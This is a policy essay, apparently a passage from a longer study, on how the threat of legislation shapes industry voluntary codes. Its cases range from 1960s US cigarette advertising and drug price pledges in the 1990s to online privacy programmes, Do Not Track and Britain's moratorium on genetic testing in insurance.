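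The code was strict on paper. Members agreed not to advertise in programmes or publications aimed mainly at people under 21, or in comics and college media. Models had to be at least 25, and athletes could not endorse a brand. Advertisements could not present smoking as essential to success or sexual attraction. An independent administrator had to approve advertisements before use, and could publicise a violation and demand damages of up to $100,000. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began without comparable powers. The companies chose Robert Meyner, a former governor of New Jersey, as administrator, but he had power only over members, and a company could leave.

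The code took effect in January 1965 and changed advertisements less than its terms suggest. Pontius found that youthful models and sports heroes disappeared and that claims about filters became less blatant. But the makers of Carlton replaced the tar and nicotine figures on the packet with "extra mild", which many smokers, after thirty years of health advertising, probably took to mean much the same thing. Changing the voice track of one Camel commercial cost about $400. Even replacing all of a brand's television commercials would have cost only about $100,000, when brands were spending $1 million to $10 million a year on advertising.

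The biggest gap was in television. The code kept cigarette commercials out of programmes aimed mainly at people under 21, but children also watched programmes made for adults. Meyner let the manufacturers judge which programmes appealed to the young and did not check audiences himself. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, reported in *In the Matter of Amendment of Part* (1969) that by 1968 children aged 2 to 11 accounted for more than 13% of all viewings of television cigarette commercials, and teenagers for another 10%. Children's exposure had risen by over 13% in a year. Companies could therefore obey the code while children saw more of their advertising.

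### From the code to the broadcast ban

In July 1965 Congress required a mild warning on cigarette packets and barred the FTC from requiring one in advertisements. The Senate had wanted the bar to last three years, but a conference committee made it four, according to the University of Delaware Library's *Cigarette Labeling*. Pontius thinks the code obviously helped the industry win this restriction on the FTC. Members of Congress from tobacco states did argue that the industry deserved a chance to show what the code could do, although the FTC's chairman had told the Senate that the code had produced "no material improvements". But the industry also had powerful allies and many medical witnesses who disputed the evidence against smoking, so Congress might have restrained the FTC anyway.

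If the code had depended on the FTC's threat, it should have weakened once Congress removed that threat. Two members did leave, Lorillard in March 1966 and American Tobacco by 1967. But Lorillard resigned in the same week that the trade press reported a change in FTC policy. The commission had discouraged companies from advertising tar and nicotine levels since 1960, and it now called such claims desirable. Meyner refused to go along with the change.

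Calfee (1985), in *Cigarette Advertising, Health Information and Regulation Before 1970*, explains why a company might make these claims. Advertising a brand as less dangerous reminds people that all cigarettes are dangerous, which hurts the whole industry. But the advertiser bears only part of that loss and may win customers from its rivals, especially if it is small. Calfee argues that agreements against such advertising rarely last without government support. This fits Lorillard's exit better than the 1965 law does, because the FTC had just stopped supporting the exclusion of tar figures from advertising. Calfee also thinks that leaving out the figures was bad for smokers. The average tar and nicotine content of cigarettes sold fell by more than a third between 1957 and 1960, when companies advertised the figures, and fell much more slowly after they stopped.

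The threat returned in 1969 in a much stronger form. Congress's limits on the agencies were due to expire on 1 July, and in February the FCC proposed to ban cigarette commercials from radio and television. Inaction by Congress, which industries can usually count on, would this time have freed the agencies to act. According to Time's *The Rising Battle over Cigarette Advertising*, the FCC was challenging Congress to write a tougher law or let the old one lapse.

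The FCC asked broadcasters to act voluntarily and offered to delay its decision for a reasonable time while they considered doing so. It pointed out that they already refused advertisements for hard liquor, which American distillers also kept off the air under their own voluntary ban until 1996. Giving up cigarette advertisements would cost broadcasters much more. Cigarette companies spent $244.4 million on radio and television in 1967, more than three-quarters of their advertising budgets.

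On 22 July 1969, Joseph Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, told a Senate subcommittee that cigarette manufacturers were willing to stop advertising on radio and television (the date is from the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969*). They would stop at the end of the year if broadcasters cooperated, and otherwise by September 1970, when their contracts ran out. Time's *Tobacco the Dike Breaks* reports that the FCC and FTC promised to drop their own proposals if the plan worked. The offer was a far larger concession than the 1964 code, which had left most television advertising alone, and it came five months after a threat that was also far larger.

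Congress turned the offer into a law, which President Nixon signed in April 1970. The National Commission on Marihuana and Drug Abuse's *History of Tobacco Regulation* says legislators delayed the ban by a day, to the end of 1 January 1971, so that broadcasters could earn money from cigarette commercials during the New Year's Day football games. The companies had offered to leave the air by September 1970, so the law gave them about three more months of broadcast advertising.

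The companies may not have minded the ban much. Since 1967 the FCC had required stations that carried cigarette commercials to give significant time to the case against smoking, and it dropped this requirement once the commercials ended. In 1979 the political scientist Doron argued that the ban served the tobacco industry's interests, and noted that cigarette consumption had been falling before 1971 but then began to rise. A law would also prevent companies from free riding by advertising while their competitors held back, which a promise could not do. The companies therefore probably made their 1969 offer partly because of the threat of legislation and partly because they were willing to accept a law that bound everyone.

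Tobacco companies' private documents from other countries show that they weighed possible concessions against the threat of legislation. According to a 1969 British American Tobacco memo discussed in *Inhaling Democracy*, West German manufacturers were willing to give up television advertising if the pressure for legislation became too great. West Germany's 1974 law banned cigarette advertising on television and radio, much less than the industry had expected. *The tobacco industry’s thwarting of marketing restrictions and health warnings in Lebanon* describes an industry strategy from 2000 that proposed choosing marketing practices to give up, preferably voluntarily but if necessary "under threat of legislative amendment". The planners hoped to settle the matter "for many years to come". These documents are better evidence of motive than the companies' public statements, but they don't reveal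 what American executives were thinking in 1964.

One smaller American promise lasted much longer than the threat that produced it. In August 1970 the FTC proposed a rule requiring cigarette companies to print tar and nicotine figures in their advertisements, and suspended it when they agreed to do so voluntarily. Calfee found the figures still appearing in 1985. The FTC tested cigarettes itself and monitored the advertisements, so it would have noticed quickly if a company had stopped printing them.

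### Food advertising to children

American food companies set up the Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative in 2006. Members pledged to advertise only healthier products in programmes aimed at children, but each company defined "healthier" for itself. No ban was pending. The closest thing to a threat came from the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health. It recommended that Congress legislate if voluntary efforts failed to change advertising on children's television.

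The first pledges achieved very little. *Trends in Children's Exposure to Food and Beverage Advertising on Television* reports that children aged 2 to 11 still saw more than 4,000 food-related advertisements in 2009. Of the food and drink advertisements they saw, 84% were for products high in saturated fat, trans fat, sugar or sodium. The figure was 98% for the advertisements that the pledges covered, which were those that member companies ran on children's programmes. Most members had probably kept their pledges, since a company that writes its own definition of a healthy product can easily meet it.

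Four federal agencies, including the FTC, proposed stricter nutrition guidelines in April 2011. In July the initiative announced that it would replace its members' separate definitions with uniform limits on calories, saturated fat, sugar and sodium. *Nutrition Recommendations and the Children’s Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative’s 2014 Approved* makes clear that the federal guidelines would also have been voluntary. So although the sequence looks like a response to a threat, the guidelines threatened companies only if they expected something binding to follow or feared the embarrassment of falling short of an official standard.

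The federal proposal stalled that December, when Congress told the agencies to weigh its costs and benefits before finishing it. They never issued a final version. The industry's uniform criteria were not due to take effect until 2014, so companies had two years to abandon them, but they went ahead. The initiative adopted stricter criteria in 2020, years after the federal proposal stalled (Jensen, Fleming-Milici and Harris, 2023, *Are U.S. food and beverage companies now advertising healthy products to children*). This is evidence against the idea that a code needs a continuing threat. A simpler explanation than belief in the code is that companies had already reformulated their products and critics kept publishing measurements of their advertising.

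The improvement was also modest. *The Presence of Added Sugars and Other Sweeteners* found that in 2022 more than 60% of the food and drink advertisements children saw, both on children's programmes and across all television, were still for products high in saturated fat, trans fat, sodium or sugar. That is lower than the 84% in 2009, though the researchers may have used different standards in the two years.

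Even strict criteria would have missed much of the advertising, because they applied only to children's television. *Nutrition Recommendations* reports that children saw 10 to 13 food advertisements a day on television and that only half of these ran during programmes made for children. The cigarette code had the same weakness forty years earlier. An industry that defines children's advertising by the intended audience restricts it only during programmes that few adults watch, and not during the popular ones that families watch together.

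### Pauses in advertising new drugs

The United States and New Zealand are the only countries that fully allow companies to advertise prescription drugs to the public. Vioxx, an arthritis drug, was among the most heavily advertised in the early 2000s. Doctors had prescribed it to more than 80 million patients by the time its maker, Merck, withdrew it in September 2004 because it increased the risk of heart problems. *Medicines Information and the Regulation of the Promotion of Pharmaceuticals* describes how the withdrawal brought scrutiny to American policy on drug advertising.

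Kravitz (2006), in *Author's Reply*, argues for a two-year moratorium on advertising new drugs to consumers. Regulators approve drugs after limited trials, and some risks appear only later. Advertising can bring in hundreds of thousands of patients before anyone knows about those risks. A two-year moratorium on advertising Vioxx would have ended in May 2001, more than three years before Merck withdrew the drug, so it would not have prevented all the harm. But doctors would have had two years of experience with Vioxx before patients began asking for it by name.

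In 2005, members of Congress were calling for a mandatory delay before companies could advertise new drugs to consumers. Bristol-Myers Squibb promised in June to wait a year after a drug came on the market. In August, Pfizer promised to wait at least six months, and the industry's trade association published a code. The code asked companies to spend an appropriate amount of time educating doctors about a new drug before advertising it to patients. It set no minimum, so a company could comply after a few weeks if it thought that was long enough.

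The threat was also weaker than it sounded. *Strategies for patient empowerment through the promotion of medicines in Israel* points out that a ban on this kind of advertising would need an act of Congress and would raise difficult free speech questions. The drug safety law that Congress passed in 2007 did not include a mandatory delay. Cigarette companies had faced an agency that already claimed the power to ban their commercials, whereas a ban on drug advertising would have had to pass Congress and then be defended in court. Drug companies promised delays of six months or a year, well short of the two years that critics wanted. That is roughly what one would expect from a moderate threat, but the Vioxx scandal alone could also explain it.

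It is hard to tell whether the pauses changed anything. *Self-reported responsiveness to direct-to-consumer drug advertising and medication use* puts spending on consumer drug advertising at $4.2 billion in 2005 and $5.4 billion in 2006, the first full year after the promises. The two figures come from different publications, so the true rise may be smaller. Spending then fell for a time, but *Physicians Treating Alzheimer’s Disease Patients Should Be Aware that Televised Direct-to-Consumer Advertising* reports that it reached $9.6 billion in 2016, up from $2.1 billion in 1997. These figures don't show that any company broke its promise, because a company that paused advertising only for new drugs could still spend more on older ones. A proper test would compare the time between each drug's approval and its first consumer advertisement, before and after 2005.

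### A British law with a date

Britain's restrictions on advertising less healthy food are the clearest example of the bridging effect among these cases. The law, which Parliament passed in 2022, bans television advertisements for identifiable less healthy products before 9pm and paid online advertisements for them at any time. The government originally planned to apply it from January 2023 and later moved the date to 1 October 2025, according to Taylor Wessing's *HFSS promotion placement and advertising* (2025).

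In May 2025 the government postponed the restrictions again, to 5 January 2026, to add an exemption for brand advertising that does not identify a less healthy product. In return, it asked the industry to follow them from 1 October anyway. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) reports that the Advertising Association led a joint letter promising to do so, signed by broadcasters, publishers and other trade associations.

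A House of Lords committee judged the promise ultimately unenforceable, and the Advertising Standards Authority, which handles complaints about British advertising, confirmed that it would not investigate advertisements that appeared before 5 January (Mondaq's *Less healthy food advertising restrictions* (2025)). The government still expected companies to comply, and CMS's *Delays to crunch time* warned advertisers not to treat the delay as a grace period.

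The deterrent effect cannot explain this restraint in the usual way, because the companies could no longer prevent the law. Bridging explains it well. The promise covered only 14 weeks, although these included Christmas, and a company that kept it knew exactly when its rivals would have to do the same. Advertisers had also been preparing for the October date, so many had little left to change. Broadcasters had signed too, which made cheating on television harder because a company would have needed a channel willing to run its advertisement.

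The companies were partly waiting for a law, but they were also keeping an agreement with the government, and breaking it carried a different threat. In *IPA reminds agencies of importance of LHF Voluntary Agreement with Government*, Lindsay (2025) told advertising agencies that the government would be watching and that a breach could count against the industry when ministers considered future restrictions, "whatever the sector". The exemption for brand advertising also did not take effect until 31 October (Osborne Clarke, 2025), so the industry had a reason not to annoy ministers during the first month.

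The Advertising Association, which led the joint letter, reported "strong compliance" in the run-up to Christmas in its *AA Comment on Less Healthy Food Advertising Restrictions Take Legal Effect* (2026). The industry was judging its own promise, after a period in which the regulator was not investigating complaints. But the restrictions took legal effect on 5 January, as Osborne Clarke's *UK LHF advertising restrictions in force* (2026) confirms, so even weak compliance would have mattered for only a few months. Poor compliance with the American codes, by contrast, could continue for years.

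### How closely the codes followed the threats

| Code or promise | Threat at the time | Advertising it left out | What happened to the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cigarettes, 1964 | FTC rules in preparation | Adult programmes that children watched | Congress blocked the FTC for four years |
| US cigarettes, 1969 | FCC ban proposed, limits on agencies expiring | Print and billboards | A broadcast ban took effect in January 1971 |
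| US children's food, 2011 | Voluntary federal guidelines proposed | General programmes | The federal proposal stalled |
| US children's food, 2020 | No comparable federal proposal | General programmes | No federal rule followed |
| New US drugs, 2005 | Calls in Congress for a mandatory delay | Older drugs | Congress did not impose a delay |
| UK less healthy food, 2025 | Law already passed, date fixed | Brand advertising without an identifiable product | The law took effect 14 weeks later |

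Most of these promises came soon after a threat appeared or grew. The main exception is the 2020 food criteria, which made a code stricter after the threat had gone. The largest American concession came when agencies were ready to act without Congress, which suggests that companies respond to who is making a threat as well as to what it would cost them. But the concession may also have come because the evidence against cigarettes was far stronger than the evidence against any food, and because public opinion had changed a lot by 1969.

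The threats were much more effective at producing codes than at getting those codes to cover the advertising that mattered most. This fits the experiments by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, in which an undemanding programme satisfied most people as long as the whole industry joined it. The food companies' first pledges had little effect on the advertising children saw, but they meant that anyone proposing a law had to explain why a voluntary programme with many large members was not enough.

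It is harder to establish whether the codes delayed laws, because nobody can observe what Congress would have done without them. The cigarette code probably helped cause some of the six-year delay between its start and the broadcast ban, but tobacco's allies in Congress might have achieved much of that delay on their own. In the food and drug cases, industry lobbying and the US Constitution's protection of speech could each have stopped a law without a code. The British case links a promise to a delay most directly, since the government made the promise a condition of changing the law and used the extra three months to write the exemption that advertisers wanted.

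## What happens to restraint when the threat recedes?

If companies keep voluntary promises because of the threat of legislation, they should start to back out once the threat has passed. Two American industries offer a fairly direct test, because the risk of a new law rose sharply for each and then fell. Drug companies promised to limit their price rises before and during President Clinton's attempt to reform health care in 1993–94. Internet companies set up privacy programmes in the late 1990s, let most of them lapse, and made a new promise in 2012.

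### Drug prices and the Clinton health plan

In 1990 the drug maker Merck pledged to raise its prices no faster than inflation. No other major company joined it at the time. By March 1993, when the new administration was drafting its health plan, nine companies had made the pledge, and another twelve did so later that year. Leaks that spring suggested the plan would include price controls. During the year the administration worked on the plan, drug company shares fell by more than 40% relative to the market.

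Ellison and Wolfram (2006), in *Coordinating on Lower Prices*, studied the list prices of 106 best-selling drugs from 1989 to 1996. In the six months to October 1993, when reform looked most likely, manufacturers changed 162 prices, counting each strength and package size of a drug separately. Just over half of those changes (82) were increases of almost exactly 4.2%. Increases had never clustered so tightly before, and earlier clusters were usually at a round figure such as 5%.

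Consumer prices had not risen by more than 4% a year since July 1991, so 4.2% was slightly above the inflation rate that companies had promised not to exceed. The only relevant figure that Ellison and Wolfram could match to 4.2% was the rise in manufacturers' drug prices during 1992, which the president of the industry's trade association had quoted in a speech. The companies may therefore have measured their restraint against their industry's previous price rises.

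Companies that earned more of their revenue from drugs for the elderly were more likely to choose 4.2%, although the statistical evidence is fairly weak. They had particular reason to worry about price controls, because the government could easily have imposed them through Medicare, its insurance programme for older people. A year earlier, these companies had tended to raise prices by more than 4.2%. Companies with many years left on their patents also had a lot to lose from price controls, but they were no more likely than others to coordinate.

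Ellison and Wolfram also looked at what buyers actually paid for antibiotics and found much weaker signs of coordination in those prices. List prices are public, so holding them down was the most visible way to show restraint, regardless of what happened to privately negotiated discounts.

In March 1993 the trade association asked the Justice Department for an exemption from antitrust law so that it could audit its members' separate pledges and deal with any company that broke its word. The association said the arrangement would be temporary and would end if Clinton's plan became law, but it did not say what would happen if the plan failed. The department refused on 1 October. Congress shelved the plan in September 1994, and each company could then decide for itself whether to keep its pledge.

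Suppose a drug costs $100 and its maker would normally raise the price by 7% a year. If the company limits one year's rise to 4% and then returns to 7%, the drug costs $111.28 after two years instead of $114.49. To reach $114.49, the company would have to raise the price by about 10% in the second year. Ellison and Wolfram found little evidence that the companies under most political pressure sped up their price rises afterwards, so buyers seem to have kept the benefit. They mention this in their conclusion but do not test it separately.

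The pledges held less well. By 1994, about 17 large drug companies had promised to keep price increases within inflation. That year, the prices of the 20 most commonly prescribed drugs rose by 4.3% on average, while the cost of living rose by 2.7%, according to figures from the consumer group Families USA in The Pharma Letter's *20 leading US drugs price increases slammed*. KFF Health News' *Déjà Voodoo* reports that Senator David Pryor found in the same year that many manufacturers were raising prices far faster than inflation, especially for their most profitable drugs. Families USA later reported that the prices of the drugs older Americans used most had outpaced inflation in each of the six years to 2000.

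These findings don't contradict Ellison and Wolfram's. The 4.3% rise in 1994 is close to the 4.2% that companies had settled on in 1993, so companies could exceed inflation without raising prices any faster than before. However, the two figures cover different sets of drugs. Many companies could also say they had kept their word, because they had promised to limit the average rise across all their products, which left them free to charge more for the popular ones.

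The promises may have had little to do with the absence of a rebound. The prices buyers actually paid for antibiotics fell slightly, on average, in every half-year from October 1993 to April 1996, continuing long after Congress had given up on the plan. These figures cover only one type of drug and include cheap generics, but they suggest that bargaining and competition were holding some prices down. The FTC also investigated the pledges as possible price fixing, which gave companies a legal reason to stop making them.

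Pfizer made a later promise in July 2018, after President Trump criticised it on Twitter. It deferred a round of price increases until the end of the year or until his plan for drug prices took effect, whichever came first (International Business Times, *Trump Told Pfizer CEO Price Hikes Hurt His Drug Plan*). The drugs involved brought in only a small part of Pfizer's revenue. *Months After Trump Scolded Pfizer About Raising Drug Prices* (Kelleher, 2018) reported that by mid-November the company was planning to raise the prices of 41 drugs, most of them by 5%. This did not break Pfizer's promise, which was to wait a few months at most.

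### Privacy programmes that came and went

American companies founded a series of privacy programmes from 1997, while the FTC was examining what websites and data brokers did with personal information and some members of Congress wanted a law. Gellman and Dixon (2011), in *Many Failures*, followed the leading programmes over the next decade.

| Programme | Founded | Early members | What became of it |
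|---|---|---|---|
| Individual Reference Services Group | 1997 | 14 companies that sold information about individuals | Closed in September 2001 |
| Online Privacy Alliance | 1998 | More than 60 companies and associations | Little or no activity after 2001 |
| BBBOnline Privacy Program | 1998 | 244 companies by 2000 | Stopped accepting applications in 2007 |
| Network Advertising Initiative | 1999 | 12 advertising companies | Two members by 2002, revived in 2008 |
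| Privacy Leadership Initiative | 2000 | Large firms including IBM, Ford and AT&T | Handed its work to others in 2002 |

The Network Advertising Initiative is the most informative of these because the pressure on it returned. Its members tracked people across websites to target advertisements, and promised to let people opt out. Its rules required audits, but Gellman and Dixon found no evidence that anyone had carried them out. By 2002 the FTC had lost interest in the subject and only two members remained. When the FTC scheduled a new meeting on such advertising in 2007, several companies joined or said they would, and the initiative drafted stricter principles the following year.

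Companies joined just as the FTC was about to hold a meeting, which is good evidence that membership depended on official attention, although online advertising had also grown by then, so there were more companies to recruit. The collapse of many internet companies after 2000 could explain the fall in membership without any change in the threat, but it can't so easily explain when companies joined.

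When the Individual Reference Services Group closed, its lawyer said that a recent financial privacy law had made it unnecessary. Gellman and Dixon point out that the law did not cover the group's members and was almost two years old. They cite reports from the time that members no longer wanted to pay for the group because they had stopped feeling threatened. For most of the other programmes, they infer the motive from the timing. Dixon also runs a privacy campaign group. The pair treat any programme's disappearance as a failure, which may be unfair to one that was meant only to run an advertising campaign.

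BBBOnline fits the pattern poorly. It required more of its members than the others did, including independent verification and a service for settling customers' complaints, yet it outlasted most of them by about five years. It then stopped accepting applications around the time the FTC was regaining interest. Gellman and Dixon suspect that companies found it too demanding. If they are right, its requirements affected its survival more than the changing threat did.

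### The promise to honour Do Not Track

In December 2010 FTC staff proposed a single setting that would let people refuse online tracking everywhere and said that either a law or strong self-regulation could provide it. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes technical standards for the web, set up a working group on the idea in 2011.

The mechanism, called Do Not Track, was a setting in the browser. When a person turned it on, the browser sent a short signal, "DNT: 1", with every request for a web page or for an advertisement on that page. The signal did not block anything. *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019), the specification for the signal, left it to a separate document to define what a company receiving it had to do. Do Not Track could therefore work only if advertisers chose to honour it.

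On 23 February 2012 the White House proposed a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights and said it would ask Congress to enact it. The same day, the Digital Advertising Alliance promised that its members would respect the choices about tracking that people made in their browsers. The alliance represented more than 400 companies, according to Hunton Privacy Blog's *Digital Advertising Alliance Supports Browser Based Choice Mechanism* (2012), and its lawyer put its coverage at about 90% of businesses. If a company broke its pledge, the FTC could treat that as deceiving the public, according to Next TV's *Industry Commits to Enforceable Browser-Based Do Not Track*.

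The companies' promise was unclear. The next morning, the computer scientist Ed Felten compared the announcements in a message to the working group, *Re: White House event* (Felten, 2012). The White House had said that companies would use Do Not Track. The alliance had said only that it would add browser signals to the ways people could express a preference "under the DAA Principles", its own rules. A company could therefore respond to the signal and still collect whatever data those rules allowed.

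The talks went badly. Microsoft announced in 2012 that its next browser would send the signal unless people turned it off, and advertisers objected that a signal sent by default would not reflect a real choice. The final specification is consistent with their objection, as it requires browsers to leave the setting off until a person chooses it. But the alliance had already left the working group in September 2013. W3C continued without it and in April 2016 published a draft of the separate compliance rules, which few companies adopted. It closed the group on 17 January 2019 because, according to the notice by Jia (2019), "adoption has not proceeded".

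Congress had not passed the privacy bill of rights by then, so the sequence broadly fits the claim that restraint depends on a threat. The timing fits less well, because the alliance left the talks about a year and a half after its promise, when the administration still wanted a law. The administration did not publish its draft bill until 2015. The advertisers may already have judged that Congress would not act. They may also have discovered during the talks that honouring the signal would cost more than they expected.

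Browser makers and advertisers faced the same political conditions but behaved differently. By 2018 all the major browsers could send the Do Not Track signal, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018). Adding the setting costs a browser maker very little, whereas an advertiser that honours the signal loses data it can sell or use. This is fairly strong evidence that cost affects which promises companies keep, although some browser makers also had their own reasons to advertise privacy.

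A binding law did not save the voluntary standard either. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply in May 2018, and the working group had extended its remit to see whether the signal could help websites manage consent under the regulation. But the GDPR did not require websites to use Do Not Track, and they asked people for permission in other ways.

### Four things that can happen to a promise

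When a threat recedes, a promise can end openly, lapse quietly, continue in a weaker form, or last because keeping it has become easy or habitual. The cases suggest which conditions make each outcome more likely.

| Outcome | Cost of restraint | Rivals | Outside monitoring | End date | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open repeal | Grows the longer restraint lasts | Free to resume at about the same time | Resumption is easy to see | A date or condition | Pfizer's 2018 price deferral |
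| Quiet lapse | High enough to notice | Many never joined | Little or none | None | Network Advertising Initiative |
| Survival in a weaker form | High in full, low on a narrow reading | Many make similar promises | Outsiders can check the claim more easily than the conduct | Usually none | Drug price pledges of the 1990s |
| Survival as a cheap or habitual practice | Low | Matter little | Useful but not essential | Usually none | The Do Not Track setting in browsers |

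Openly abandoning a promise is embarrassing, so a company will usually want a respectable reason for doing it. If the promise had an end date, the company can resume after that date and still say that it kept its word. A company with an open-ended promise has to explain what has changed, as Axon did when it returned to facial recognition. The data brokers had no good explanation in 2001 and cited a law that did not apply to them.

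If nobody is checking, a company can avoid that embarrassment by letting its commitment lapse without an announcement. The Online Privacy Alliance kept its website for at least a decade after it had stopped doing much. This kind of lapse is more likely when a company's rivals haven't accepted the same limits. The Network Advertising Initiative apparently never included most of the companies that used this kind of advertising, so its members accepted limits that many competitors ignored. Rubinstein's *Privacy and Regulatory Innovation* lists weak incentives to take part among the reasons critics call privacy self-regulation a failure.

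Companies are more likely to weaken a promise than drop it when they still gain something by claiming to keep it. The Platform for Privacy Preferences, a privacy scheme, let websites describe their data practices in a code that browsers could read. Websites kept these descriptions because Internet Explorer blocked some cookies, the small files used for tracking, from sites without an acceptable one. Gellman and Dixon report a 2010 study of more than 33,000 sites that used short versions of the descriptions. It found errors on 11,176 sites, and almost all the faulty descriptions still got the sites' cookies past the browser's default settings.

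Restraint needs much less support when it costs a company little. Cigarette companies were still printing tar figures in their advertisements 15 years after the FTC suspended its rule, and Microsoft lost no existing customers when it paused sales of facial recognition to American police. Habit may also have helped to keep the tar figures, which had become a normal part of an advertisement, but it is hard to separate habit from low cost because a company rarely has to decide whether to continue a practice it hardly notices.

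These conditions come from a small number of cases and would need testing on others. They also affect each other. Companies write their own promises, and a company that expects restraint to be expensive is more likely to ask for an end date or choose vague wording. The end date may then predict an early return without causing it. Gellman and Dixon propose requiring companies to join a privacy programme for a fixed number of years and commit the money for the whole period. Unlike Pfizer's deadline, a minimum term like that would stop members from leaving as soon as officials lost interest.

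### Cases that do not fit

Some companies restrained themselves before the threat was serious. Merck made its pledge in 1990, three years before the Clinton plan, and none of its major rivals joined it at the time. It earned 58% of its revenue from drugs for the elderly, so it may have seen the threat earlier than they did. But it may also have valued its reputation more, or expected its sales to grow without large price rises.

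Other companies tightened their promises after the threat of legislation had gone, as American food companies did with their advertising criteria in 2020. The claim that restraint depends on a threat seems too strong for industries like theirs, where compliance has become cheap and outsiders keep publishing measurements.

Official backing does not guarantee compliance either. From 2000 the US Commerce Department ran the Safe Harbor scheme, which let American companies receive personal data from Europe if they declared that they followed certain privacy rules. Three studies found that many of these companies did not follow the rules, and the problem seems to have grown over time. Companies still had a strong reason to sign up, because membership let them import the data, but they had much less reason to comply, since the department did not audit them and enforcement was rare.

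### When the problem fades with the threat

A threat often recedes because the problem behind it has become less serious, which also gives companies and scientists a good reason to relax. This is the best explanation of what happened to the recombinant DNA guidelines, and it could also explain some of the evidence on prices. Ellison and Wolfram describe an earlier study which found that, during the oil shocks of the late 1970s, large American oil companies were more likely to hold down home heating oil prices when television news covered the shortage heavily. This suggests that restraint rose and fell with political pressure, though Ellison and Wolfram point out that the amount of coverage may itself have depended on oil prices.

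The objection is weaker for the Clinton plan. It failed for many reasons, including opposition from business and consumer groups, and most of those reasons had nothing to do with drug prices. In 1994, prices of popular drugs were still rising faster than those of other goods. But drug price increases had slowed considerably between 1992 and 1993, so the problem had become somewhat less urgent. If the companies' restraint caused part of that slowdown, it may have made price controls look less necessary, although Ellison and Wolfram do not think it defeated the reform.

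Online privacy is the hardest case to explain this way. In 2000 the FTC concluded that self-regulation had fallen well short of the protection consumers wanted, and recommended a law. Congress did not pass one, and the self-regulatory programmes faded anyway. Advertisers developed ways of tracking people that the Network Advertising Initiative's opt-out did not cover, including files that stayed on a computer after its owner deleted ordinary cookies.

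## Can governments keep a threat credible for years?

A government that accepts a promise instead of passing a law usually needs the promise to last for years. The threat of legislation then has to last too, and the American privacy programmes suggest that it often doesn't.

The company from the earlier examples would lose 100 from a law. Suppose it pays 40 each time it renews its restraint, and that breaking its promise would bring a 0.6 chance of the law while keeping it removes that risk. A breach would then cost the company 60 on average, so it does better to keep its promise. Now suppose the chance of the law falls by a fifth each year. A breach would cost 48 on average after one year but only about 38 after two, so the company keeps its promise at the first renewal and breaks it at the second.

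### Why threats fade

A bill can lapse at an election even when the government wins. Australia's Labor government put new licensing rules for foreign financial firms into a 2023 bill, but Parliament had not passed them when it dissolved for the 2025 election, according to evidence given to the Senate Economics Legislation Committee. Labor won but had to introduce a new bill. Financial companies wanted those rules, and a government is less likely to reintroduce a bill that companies oppose.

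Other priorities can also delay legislation. In 2018 an Australian parliamentary committee recommended an urgent ban on life insurers using genetic test results to decide whom to cover and at what price. The government did not respond. In March 2021 researchers asked why. A-GLIMMER (2022), their project's interim report, records the reply that the Treasurer had advised that the government was committed to carrying out reforms from a royal commission on financial services.

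Companies can also outlast their critics. A firm with money at stake will pay lobbyists every year, but public anger after a scandal may last a few months, and the ministers who made the threat move on to other jobs.

The threat of legislation can weaken because companies behave well, and this cause is the hardest to counter. Experiments show that voluntary programmes reduce support for laws, and companies that keep their promises give legislators fewer examples of harm to cite. A threat may therefore be weakest after several years of good compliance.

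### Dates, reserve powers and drafts

One remedy is a review date with a stated consequence. In 1995 a committee of British MPs recommended giving insurers a year to propose their own solution on genetic tests or face legislation. The government did not accept the idea, as the MP Lynne Jones recalled in the UK Parliament debate *Genetics and insurance*.

A review date helps most if companies lose when nobody acts. American cigarette companies were in this position in 1969, when inaction by Congress would have freed two agencies to regulate them. But most reviews only invite ministers to consider a law, and a busy minister can put that off. Reviews can also be delayed for innocent reasons. The UK government delayed the first three-yearly review of Britain's current code on genetic tests from 2021 to 2022 because of COVID-19.

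Parliament can also give ministers a reserve power, which lets them impose rules by order without a new bill. Companies can then no longer count on a lack of parliamentary time or a blocked vote to stop the rules, but ministers must still be willing to use the power. After a scandal over phone hacking by newspapers, the British Parliament passed section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013. It could have made publishers that didn't join an approved regulator pay the other side's legal costs even when the publishers won. Ministers never brought it into force, most large newspapers didn't join an approved regulator, and Parliament repealed it in 2024.

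A law drafted in advance is a weaker device, since legislators still have to pass it. But it saves time and shows companies what they are trying to avoid. Drafts also go out of date. Australia's recent law on genetic tests covers tests on DNA, proteins and molecules that change how genes behave. A draft written twenty years earlier might well have missed some of these. The law lets the government update its definitions by regulation, which partly solves the problem.

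All these devices depend on someone noticing when companies break their promise. Outside measurement can reveal this, but the chemical industry's record shows that publishing the figures may achieve little without a penalty.

### Britain's moratorium on genetic tests

Life insurers charge people according to their risk of dying or falling ill, and a genetic test can reveal some of that risk before symptoms appear. Insurers worry that people who know they are at high risk will buy more cover at ordinary prices, while doctors worry that patients will avoid useful tests so they have nothing to disclose.

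In April 2001 the British health secretary, Alan Milburn, said the government was prepared to introduce a moratorium if its advisers, the Human Genetics Commission, recommended one (Good Returns, *Moratrium on genetic testing mooted*, 2001). A few days later the commission's head, Helena Kennedy, accused the insurer Norwich Union of using a breast cancer test that the official review committee had not approved. The committee had so far approved only one test, for Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder (Insurance Journal, 2001). The industry already had a code limiting its use of tests, and Kennedy accused it of breaking its promise. The threat to insurers grew partly because critics thought they had not kept to an earlier commitment.

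That autumn the insurers' trade association agreed a five-year moratorium with the government, starting on 1 November. Insurers would ask for genetic test results only for certain diseases and large policies, and the government would not bring forward restrictive legislation, according to The Scientist's *Insurance companies announce genetic testing halt*. In a written answer on the day the moratorium began, Lord Hunt said for the government that a government committee would monitor compliance and that ministers would legislate if necessary after "serious and persistent non-compliance" (UK Parliament, 2001).

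Insurers therefore knew what could prompt legislation and who would be monitoring them. The threat was still fairly uncertain, because ministers would decide what counted as serious and would then need to get a bill through Parliament.

The government has not so far needed a credible threat to sustain its agreement with insurers on genetic testing, which has lasted for more than two decades. The *Code on genetic testing and insurance*, published by the insurers' association, ABI, describes the October 2018 code as its sixth version. The previous version expired every three years unless both sides extended it, but the current one has no end date.

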